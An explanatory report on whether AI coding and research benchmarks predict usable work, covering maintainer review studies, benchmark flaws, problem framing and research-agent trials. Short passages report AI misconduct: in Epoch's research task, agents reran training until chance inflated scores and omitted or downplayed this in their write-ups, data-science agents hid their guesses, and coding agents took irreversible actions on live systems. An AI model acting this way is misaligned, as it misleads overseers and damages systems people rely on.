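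A benchmark's ranking of models can also fail to hold on new tasks. Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, kept them private, and compared five models on the public and private sets. All five scored lower on the private set, by 13 to 27 points. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public set, 78.6%, and the highest on the private set, 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, and five models is a small sample. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* also advertises datasets for sale, so the company has an interest in showing that public benchmarks fall short. Still, a benchmark that can't predict the order of models on tasks written to resemble its own is weak evidence about work that doesn't resemble them.

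To show convincingly that a benchmark predicts usable work, researchers would first use older models to estimate how scores relate to the share of outputs that people at some workplace use without repair. They would publish predictions for newer models, then give those models the workplace's incoming assignments and measure that share. Several of the models should have come out at about the same time, and among these, higher scores would have to go with more usable work. Comparing across generations isn't enough because almost every measure of AI has risen since 2023, so any two will correlate even if neither affects the other. The assignments should also be given as people actually send them, including vague ones and ones where the right response is to advise against doing the task. If the predictions held up on those assignments, it would matter very little that the benchmark didn't resemble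 the job.

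## Standards of good work that tests leave out

Programming comes closer than most work to such a trial, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide whether to use a piece of code. Besides checking that a pull request makes the program behave correctly, they send changes back for duplicating an existing function, lacking tests, touching unrelated files, or being hard for others to read.

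An unstated standard is a requirement that competent practitioners enforce but that appears in neither the prompt nor the grader. SWE-bench grades solutions with the tests that came with the human fix, so everything on that list is an unstated standard there. Benchmark builders sometimes know the standards and leave them out of the score on purpose. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), the rubric for test-writing tasks covers whether new tests are in the right place, follow the project's conventions and reuse its helper functions, but only the items on completeness affect the score. This is defensible because a test in the wrong folder still catches bugs, though a maintainer would ask for it to be moved.

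### What maintainers do with code that passes

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made an early measurement of how much these standards matter. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, staff took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to fix. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human contributors' tests in 38% of its attempts. The staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the project could merge none of them without substantial extra work.

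Only four of those 15 changes passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one didn't do what the issue asked. The issues were clear. One requested a function that cuts a string between visible characters, so that a family emoji made of several codes counts as one character, and it gave the function's name and arguments. The 26 human-written tests for this task check the function, but not whether the agent documented it or wrote tests for it, though METR considers both very important in a project of that size.

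Four changes are too few to support a percentage, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged them. METR also chose mature projects with strict requirements, so a small private project might have accepted more changes. The most informative figure may be METR's estimate that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. Such help can be useful, but it isn't automation, because a person still has to repair the output.

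METR wanted to explain why experienced developers in its earlier trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. That slowdown has probably disappeared since. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) wrote that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, though the estimate is unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

In March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes to those projects. Two of them work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person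 or an AI had written a change. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a main reason. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had really merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of changes accepted ÷ 0.68.

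A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%. On this scale, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after adjusting for the baseline, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, which may raise doubts about using their decisions as a standard. They also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged about 90% of the way there. METR then counted any change that got more than 80% of the way as a success. About 85% of the human changes passed, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so disagreements over final details do not explain the gap.

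Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. Some reviewers may have recognised the human changes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. METR also asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the test-passing changes in the earlier study, and this may have made the models look better. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there could reflect a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

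Some rejected changes failed a standard that the issue did state. METR sorted the reasons for rejection into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core function. A change in the last group doesn't fix the reported problem, but the tests missed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more of these missed failures in its changes. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on acceptance, yet many of its changes failed only on quality where its predecessor's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality. The Claude models seem to have been learning the unstated standards too, but later than the stated ones.

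METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length, but METR is confident that the difference is large. It is much less confident that acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

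METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the remaining quality problems.

### Maintainers' standards and the models of 2026

The newest model in METR's study is more than a year old. The closest thing to a repeat of the study with current models comes from benchmarks that include maintainers' requirements in their grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject any change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores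 zero, and any other change earns points for the criteria it meets.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the October version of Cognition's benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Grok 4.7 came third of the eight models listed, with 28.6%. Like FrontierCode, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) includes conditions that a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it. Practising engineers wrote its 100 change requests, which have a median length of 148 words. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

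These scores don't measure the share of ordinary work that maintainers would accept, because the builders looked for hard tasks. Pigott selected the final 100 for their difficulty to current models. Such selection lowers scores. In Cognition's June results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's scores also understate how many changes clear the blockers, since a mergeable change can still lose points for style. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers had found a problem in the original, so the benchmark may require better code than the projects did.

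The scores do show that when a task is hard and the request is brief, the best models of late 2026 still fall short of standards that maintainers care about. Many of the failures in FrontierCode 2.0 concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, and the same bug exists in a sibling part. An engineer would be expected to check the sibling part too, and an agent that fixes only the reported case fails the criterion.

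### Tests that reject good work, and maintainers who accept bad work

The automatic score can also be too low when tests require one author's choices, as the Pylint tests do with `get_annotation`. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro to find all such tasks. A filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200. Besides overly strict tests, the faults included prompts that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little.

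These errors don't cancel out exactly. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least about a tenth of the benchmark. Loose tests would account for some of these passes. A model can also pass an unfairly strict test by knowing what the original author did. One item in SWE-bench Verified requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while reasoning about this item, recalled that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

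Estimates of how often tests reject good work differ widely. METR had its maintainers look at a few rejected changes on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix, but the sample was small and not random. OpenAI reported a much higher rate for SWE-bench Verified, based on items that a strong model kept failing. In 2025, Brand and Denain of Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of items in the whole benchmark were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged every reference fix. OpenAI's audit later found more faulty items than that. The merges are good evidence that the reference fixes were acceptable, but they provide little evidence about whether the tests would accept other valid fixes.

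Newer benchmarks try to reduce how often tests pass bad solutions or fail valid ones. For FrontierCode, each author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it past the tests, then writes a valid but unusual one and checks that it passes. An AI also adapts some tests to the names a solution uses. Nearly half of Pigott's tasks come with similar control solutions.

A grader that enforces maintainers' standards can also enforce one maintainer's taste. Lu and colleagues give the example of a C++ project whose maintainer wanted every warning to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. Under the rubric, this is still a reason to reject the change, because the lines would be separated if somebody later redirected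 warnings. How serious this fault is depends on how likely that redirection is, which the maintainer knows better than someone new to the code. A maintainer of another project might reasonably have accepted the change.

Merge records from real projects look more favourable to AI than the judgements of METR's panel. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' changes it studied. (Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does.) For changes meant to make programs faster, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects merged 57% of agents' changes and 65% of people's. These figures are hard to compare with METR's because a developer who runs an agent can discard its bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and can repair the good ones. The median time to merge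 an agent's optimisation was 0.03 hours, or under two minutes, which leaves little time for a review.

A merge, like a passed test, doesn't prove that code works as promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 performance fixes that agents wrote and projects merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code. Acceptance is probably least reliable as a measure of quality where a reviewer would have to run an experiment to find the fault.

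Reviewers also apply stricter standards when they know that an AI wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the automatic checks. For added tests, 81 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a human's and 39 rated it higher. For refactoring, 146 rated it lower and 21 higher. The reviewers may be prejudiced, but refactoring is also where they have most reason to want an explanation. It is meant to improve the code without changing what the program does, so passing tests show only that nothing broke and don't measure the improvement. METR's reviewers did not know who had written each change, although some may have guessed, so suspicion of AI code is unlikely to account for most of the 24-point gap.

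### Could someone write the standards down?

Some of these standards are merely unwritten, and a few more lines in the prompt would solve the problem. Nobody told the agents to add documentation or follow the project's style, so it is not surprising that they didn't. A standard is merely unwritten if somebody could state it before the work starts, clearly enough that another person could apply it to a new case without asking. Examples include formatting rules and requirements that every public function have documentation and every bug fix have a test. A program can check many of them. FrontierCode, for example, runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code and requires them to fail, which shows that they detect the problem.

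Many projects now keep such instructions in a file for AI agents, often called AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the developers' own files. The agents followed the instructions well, but their success rate on the tests rose by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. They also explored and tested more, which made the runs more expensive. The files may still be useful, because tests that ignore a project's conventions can't measure whether agents follow them better. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for non-standard practices.

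Other standards are unwritable in advance, in the sense that any general statement of them leaves the real decision for later. "Reuse existing code where it fits" and "change only what you need to" are good advice, and most programmers would agree with both. They disagree about what fits and what is needed, and they settle it by looking at the particular change. In FrontierCode, the agents received written guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and still failed many of the maintainers' criteria. (Cognition has not published a run without the guidelines, so their effect is unknown.)

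Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of the objection in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* They used language models to extract design rules from years of code review in six projects, matched the rules to 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and had people check the matches. One rule is that a file-locking function in Django, a framework for building websites, should catch only one type of error, because catching a broader type would change behaviour that existing users rely on. Three AI judges voted on whether each agent's change satisfied the rules that applied to it.

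Yu and colleagues found almost no association between passing the tests and following the rules. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeded 0.12. The agent with the highest pass rate, 77%, satisfied all the applicable rules on 43% of issues and broke at least one on 36%, while no rule applied on the other 21%. They stress that agents satisfied the rules on fewer than half of the issues, but this understates compliance because it counts issues without an applicable rule as failures. Where a rule did apply, the agent with the highest pass rate complied a little more than half the time.

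The agents then received the rules for each issue and were told to revise their changes. After revision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule on 31% of issues, down from 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 35%, down from 40%. Most of the models also passed fewer tests after revising. In one case, an agent recognised that it should reuse an existing implementation, but it kept its own and still used that version some of the time.

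This gain is surprisingly small given how much help the agents had. Yu and colleagues chose the rules partly by looking at the accepted fix and the discussion around it, which nobody writing a prompt beforehand could have done. However, some of the remaining violations may be judging errors, since the AI judges agreed with human experts only 81% of the time. The models were also all from 2025, and newer ones may well use the same advice better. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that adding the missing rules to the prompt is enough.

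The study also shows how much work it would take to add such rules. The researchers extracted 10,885 rules. After a computer narrowed these down to 2,458 likely matches between rules and issues, human annotators still rejected more than a quarter of the matches. A project that wrote down all its rules would still need a person or a model to identify which ones applied to each issue.

People notice some rules only after somebody has broken them. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes the usual sequence. An agent produces a clean change that passes every test, an expert in the field sees that it violates a policy, and only then does the team record the policy. Yu and colleagues trace one such case through Django's history. Developers fixed a problem with duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`, and the project merged the fix after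 it passed all the tests. The developers later found that it failed with PostgreSQL, a popular database, and removed it. The rule about PostgreSQL is easy to write down now, but the experienced developers who accepted the fix evidently hadn't thought of it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose a different one. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro, given the same issue, also chose `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

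Training might still teach models standards that can't be written into a prompt. People learn such standards from examples and corrections, and a model can read a project's whole history, which no new contributor would do. Cognition's thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent could infer from the request and the existing code, and the leading models already satisfy many of them.

A round of review is the other way to supply a standard that depends on the case, and it is how human contributors get theirs. Yu and colleagues come close to testing this, but they gave agents rules prepared in advance, whereas a reviewer would have read the agent's change and replied to it. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to reach a finished change when both can revise. Such a study should also count the maintainers' time. A maintainer who has to explain what a good change would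 look like has supplied part of the specification, even if the agent writes every line of the final version.

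## Deciding what the problem is

The agents whose fixes the maintainers rejected had started with a written issue that described what to fix. Many jobs start before anyone has written one. Suppose a sales manager tells a programmer, "The dashboard is slow," meaning a page of charts where staff check figures such as orders and returns. The page takes nine seconds to load, and one panel, which counts returned goods by region, accounts for eight of them.

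The programmer could rewrite the query, the instruction that fetches the panel's figures from the database. They could also add a cache, a stored copy of the figures that the system refreshes once an hour. If nobody reads the panel, they could remove it.

| What the programmer does | What counts as success | What the programmer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the query | The same figures appear sooner | Why the query takes eight seconds |
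| Adds a cache | The page loads quickly, with figures up to an hour old | How fresh the figures must be |
| Removes the panel | The page loads quickly, without the panel | Who uses the panel, and for what |

The manager's sentence fits all three. The system's records can show where the time goes and how often anyone opens the panel, but not that an auditor needs the returns figures once a year or that the warehouse sends out lorries based on them. The manager may mind the delay only because it holds up the Monday meeting, in which case somebody could open the page five minutes early.

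Problem framing is deciding which problem to solve, within what limits and for whom. Planning starts once that is settled. A programmer who has decided to speed up a database query might plan to measure it, try a new version on a copy of the database, and install it overnight. Solving is writing the faster query. A decision is part of framing rather than planning if it changes what would count as success. If the programmer gives up on one way of rewriting the query and tries another, the goal is still to get the same figures sooner. Removing the panel that displays those figures would replace that goal with a different one.

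A benchmark item might be "bring this endpoint under 200 milliseconds", where the endpoint is the address that supplies a dashboard panel's data. The item's author has already decided that the panel should stay, that its speed is the problem, and how fast it needs to be. A model that recommended removing the panel would fail. Adding a cache would pass, even if it made the figures out of date, unless the author had thought to test for that. The item is a fair test of speeding up an endpoint, but it doesn't test whether a model can decide what the problem is, because the author did that beforehand.

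### Problem setting and problem finding

Donald Schön, who studied how architects, engineers and other professionals work, argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that their training concentrated on solving problems and neglected "problem setting", in which "we name the things to which we will attend and frame the context". He gave the example of engineers, who have good techniques for building a road once somebody has decided which road to build. That decision involves geography, money and politics, and they have no technique for making it. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, the planners have to set a new problem.

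Schön's best-known case shows how a practitioner tests a frame. An architecture student cannot make her design for a school fit an awkward slope. Her teacher, whom Schön calls Quist, tells her to impose a geometry on the site, even an arbitrary one, and then draws what follows from it. He likes some of the consequences he didn't plan, so he keeps the geometry, but he is ready to break it later. People often discover whether a frame is good only by working within it, so they can't always finish framing a problem before they start solving it. Simon made a similar point about ill-structured problems.

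The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure this ability. They distinguished presented problems, which someone gives to the solver, from discovered problems, which the solver has to find. In the main experiment in *The Creative Vision* (1976), they showed 31 art students in Chicago 27 objects on a table and asked each student to arrange some of them on a second table and draw the result. The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely the student examined them and how unusual the chosen ones were. Judges rated the drawings of students who explored more as more original, but the link between exploration and craftsmanship was weaker. About seven years later, the students who had explored more were somewhat more likely to have succeeded as artists.

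This is a correlation in a small group, and drawing a still life is very different from maintaining a dashboard. But the experiment gave people materials without telling them what to make of them, whereas almost all AI benchmark items are presented problems.

### Taking information away

AI researchers have mostly tested how models handle incomplete task descriptions, which is narrower than deciding what the problem is. They remove part of a complete description and check whether the model notices the gap, asks about it or guesses.

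In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as a short summary that kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail, especially code and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user they could question. The simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full issue and answered only from it.

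When the prompt required the agents to ask questions, the answers helped a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Sonnet 4 looked through the code first, then asked an average of four questions about things it could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, many of them about details that were in the code.

The models were much worse at recognising when they needed to ask. In a separate experiment, each model received either a full issue or a summary, with permission to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked nothing about 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Under the same prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever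 the prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement from one Claude model to the next suggests that current models would do better.

The experiment closest to problem framing is in data science, where somebody has to decide what a model should predict and how to score it. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) edited 51 prediction tasks so that the target was unclear. One task originally asked the agent to predict the "count" of bicycles hired. The edited version calls the count column `val_1`, adds a decoy column called `val_2`, and asks the agent to "predict value". The researchers built each decoy to contain the same values as the real target and tried to make it about as easy to predict. They then ran five models, first without letting them ask questions and then allowing them one question before the modelling began.

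| Model | Wrong target, no question | Right target, no question | Right target, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 55% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 26% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 27% | 71% |

(The remaining runs timed out or produced nothing the grader could score.) The first column overstates how badly the agents did, because an agent picking at random between two equally plausible columns to predict would be wrong about half the time, however skilled it was. It matters more that the agents guessed without saying so. No model mentioned the doubt in its final answer in more than 4% of runs, even though some had acknowledged it in their working. When the guess was wrong, the user would usually have received a working prediction of the wrong thing with no warning.

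Stoisser and colleagues also removed the scoring rule from 61 machine-learning competition tasks and replaced it with a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". When the prompt discouraged unnecessary questions, GPT-5.4 asked questions on none of these tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on 5% of them. Under the same kind of prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had asked questions on 94% of the tasks with two possible targets and on none of the complete ones. When the prompt encouraged questions, models also asked more often about clear tasks, and 88% of Haiku's needless questions on the target tasks were about style.

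Agents can be trained to judge better when a question is worth asking, so a failure to ask is poor evidence of a lasting limit. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one training method. Its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set, and correctly decided whether to ask for 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

### A missing fact and a missing frame

High scores on these tests would still be weak evidence that a model can frame problems. When researchers remove a fact, somebody in the experiment still has it, and the agent only has to realise that it should ask. The manager who complains about the dashboard has no such answer to give. If asked "Do you want a faster query, a cache or no panel?", the manager might reasonably reply that the programmer is the expert. A useful conversation would go on to cover who reads the figures and what they do with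 them, and it might change what the manager wants. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user replies that it doesn't have the information whenever the original issue lacks the answer.

Removing information from a task also tends to leave a visible gap. A request to "predict value" is odd when a table has two value columns, and a bug report without an error message is noticeably short. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, creates its tasks by having a model identify the core goal of a programming problem and then delete the logic that specifies it. A badly framed request often has no gap at all. "Bring this endpoint under 200 milliseconds" is complete and precise, but working on it could still waste a week. The missing scoring rules in Ambig-DS come a little closer to this, since a programmer can always use a standard rule without noticing that anything is missing, and most of the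 models rarely asked about them under the cautious prompt. However, Stoisser and colleagues warn against comparing their two sets of tasks directly because they come from different benchmarks.

Scoring is the other difficulty, because both studies grade agents on the original task, and an agent that proposed a better one would lose points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues could not use issues that were vague to begin with, because these have no complete version to compare results with. Their method therefore works only on problems that someone has already framed.

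*SWE-Clar* (2026) is closer to commissioned work. A coding agent receives a short request for new software, asks a simulated client any number of questions, decides when to stop, and builds the program. This tests whether the agent persists and can tell when it has enough information. But the client's requirements are set out in private documents before the conversation starts, and acceptance tests determine the score, so the agent is still finding out how someone else defined the problem.

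### Two tests of research judgement

Research seems a good place to look for problem framing, since researchers have to decide what is worth finding out. Two experiments from 2026 gave agents research projects with large budgets, but people had chosen the question in both.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each paper's authors wrote out their central research question for an agent without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by editing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model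 that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the predictions worse, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help from people. On NeurIPS's six-point scale, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both of which are rejections.

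Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and never returned to the search. It wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could do better than existing ones. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called it "a huge leap" to draw that conclusion from a few failed attempts.

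By writing a negative paper, the agent changed what counted as success and so reframed the problem, but it did this poorly. A researcher may rightly conclude that the original question has no good answer, but this agent had too little evidence to do so. AI reviewers were better at checking the drafts, and over fifteen rounds they found many of the faults that human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, the reviewers had listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents succeeded at the engineering, but people had set the overall problem, and the agents failed to revise their approach well when their first ideas did badly.

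Two papers are too few to establish a general rate, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The instructions also required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have encouraged the paper with the negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close, and their co-authors disagree about whether the agents' shortcomings lie in creativity, judgement or plain reasoning. A shortage of resources is a less convincing explanation, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Sol found a realistic dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without realistic data, but it spent its budget in just over two days and again ran experiments too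 small to be conclusive.

Epoch AI's experiment fixed much more in advance. In the task Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents had to invent a language-model training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the agents had not seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced this method, in which a model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then uses the feedback to recalculate how likely each part of its first attempt should have been, and training moves it towards those revised probabilities.

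Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time the figure was 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. This result may understate what the underlying model can do because, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, Anthropic limited Fable's abilities in frontier AI research.

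Epoch had set the goal, the baseline and the measure of success, so this was not a failure of framing. The agents failed to invent a good method, which is part of solving. They also had trouble with execution. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and appeared to know the human method already, still fell short of it, and Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement it after several bad experiments. The reports were also unreliable, more because the agents failed to report honestly than because they failed to check. Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

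Agents have done much better on other research tasks with a fixed measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents search for ways to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in fewer steps, and Anthropic had agents improve methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Kirgis and colleagues cite both as cases where agents outperformed human experts. A fixed target helps, but the Epoch result shows it doesn't guarantee success when the task needs a new idea.

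The AI wasn't allowed to choose the research question in either experiment, so neither proves that AI can't choose one. The personality and TabPFN projects do provide some evidence about how AI frames a problem while working on it, as Quist did at the drawing board. The agents held on to conclusions they should have doubted and gave up ideas they had barely tried. They also explored only briefly, like the art students whose drawings the judges found less original, though this comparison is only suggestive.

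### When a person supplies the frame

One could still argue that framing is a small obstacle to automation, because models can list possible ways to frame a problem in seconds. Any current model, told that a dashboard is slow, can suggest improving the query, adding a cache, or checking whether anyone needs the panel. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, experts who had spent months on the same questions thought the opening hypotheses were sensible, which is good evidence of this ability.

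People also frame problems badly. Schön complained that professionals made situations fit the techniques they already knew, and a programmer who is good at queries will tend to see a query problem. A list from a model could correct that habit. None of the experiments above compares a model's choice of frame with an ordinary employee's, so they can't show that models are worse at framing problems than the people they might replace.

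The most practical objection is that a person can often supply the frame in a sentence: "Keep the panel, and the figures can be an hour old." In Ambig-DS, a single answer raised GPT-5.4's average score from 0.32 to 0.52, most of the way to the 0.61 it earned on complete tasks. If framing takes a person a minute and the agent then does two days of work, the person has delegated nearly all of the labour. Suppose that framing takes a fraction *f* of the time a job used to need, that checking takes a fraction *c*, and that the AI does everything else. One person can then complete up to

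1 / (*f* + *c*)

times as many jobs. With *f* at 5% and *c* at 15%, that is five times as many. An employer would care about this a great deal, even though every job still needed a person at the start and at the end.

The sentence is easy to write only when somebody already knows what to put in it. Finding out that the figures can be an hour old may take a call to the warehouse and another to the auditor, and *f* has to include those calls. It also has to include any framing that becomes necessary during the work. For a slow dashboard, one decision will probably be enough for the whole job. In the TabPFN project, the researchers gave the agent a detailed frame at the start, but it went wrong hours later, when its ideas failed and it had to decide what to try next. A person could have stepped in at that point, but only by following the project closely enough to see that the tests were too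 weak.

Models don't always produce usable work when someone else frames the problem, either. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the idea and data for an article, then about forty comments over two rounds, but still preferred to start again from scratch. Many of the faults were in execution, specifically accuracy and charts, and the model is now a year old. But Epoch has since tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

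A model that assists a programmer only needs to include the right frame among its suggestions. The programmer can read three, ignore two and lose half a minute. To automate the work, the model must pick one and act on it, and a bad choice can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies instructions that leave the operation, its object or its scope unstated, and lists products from several companies whose agents have already taken irreversible actions on live systems. An agent with permission to change the dashboard might see that nobody has opened the returns panel for eleven months and delete both the panel and its query. The page would load in a second and the manager would be pleased, so nobody would notice the mistake until the auditor needed the panel.

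## Whether to rewrite or patch

Even when everyone agrees on what the returns panel should show, the programmer has to decide how much of the old code to keep. Suppose the manager wants the panel to include goods that customers return in shops as well as those they post. The code behind the panel is twelve years old and full of special cases. The programmer could patch it by adding another special case, a local change that leaves the program's design as it is. Or the programmer could rewrite it, replacing all or much of the design while keeping or improving what the program does.

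A patch takes less work now, but a rewrite may make later changes easier. The choice depends on how often the code will change, who will maintain it, which undocumented cases the old code handles and how much risk the company can accept. Most of this information is not in the repository. The project's history shows how often people changed the code and who wrote each line, but not that the company plans to buy a different system next spring or that the only person who still understands the module is about to retire. A line that skips every order from one postcode might be a mistake, or it might keep the company's own test orders out of the accounts.

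If success means the lowest total cost over the program's life, nobody can judge the choice until that life is over, and even then nobody knows what the other choice would have cost. People in the company may also disagree about which problems are worse. An accountant may fear a week of wrong figures more than years of slow changes, and the programmers who have to make those changes may disagree.

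### Debt, old bug fixes and theories

In a 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, the programmer Ward Cunningham wrote that "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt" (quoted in *Managing Technical Debt*). A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until then, the extra time they spend working with code that isn't quite right is the interest. Cunningham thought that objects, which divide a program into self-contained parts, made this rewriting practical. Rewriting didn't mean throwing the whole program away. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalls coining the phrase to explain the refactoring that the WyCash team was doing.

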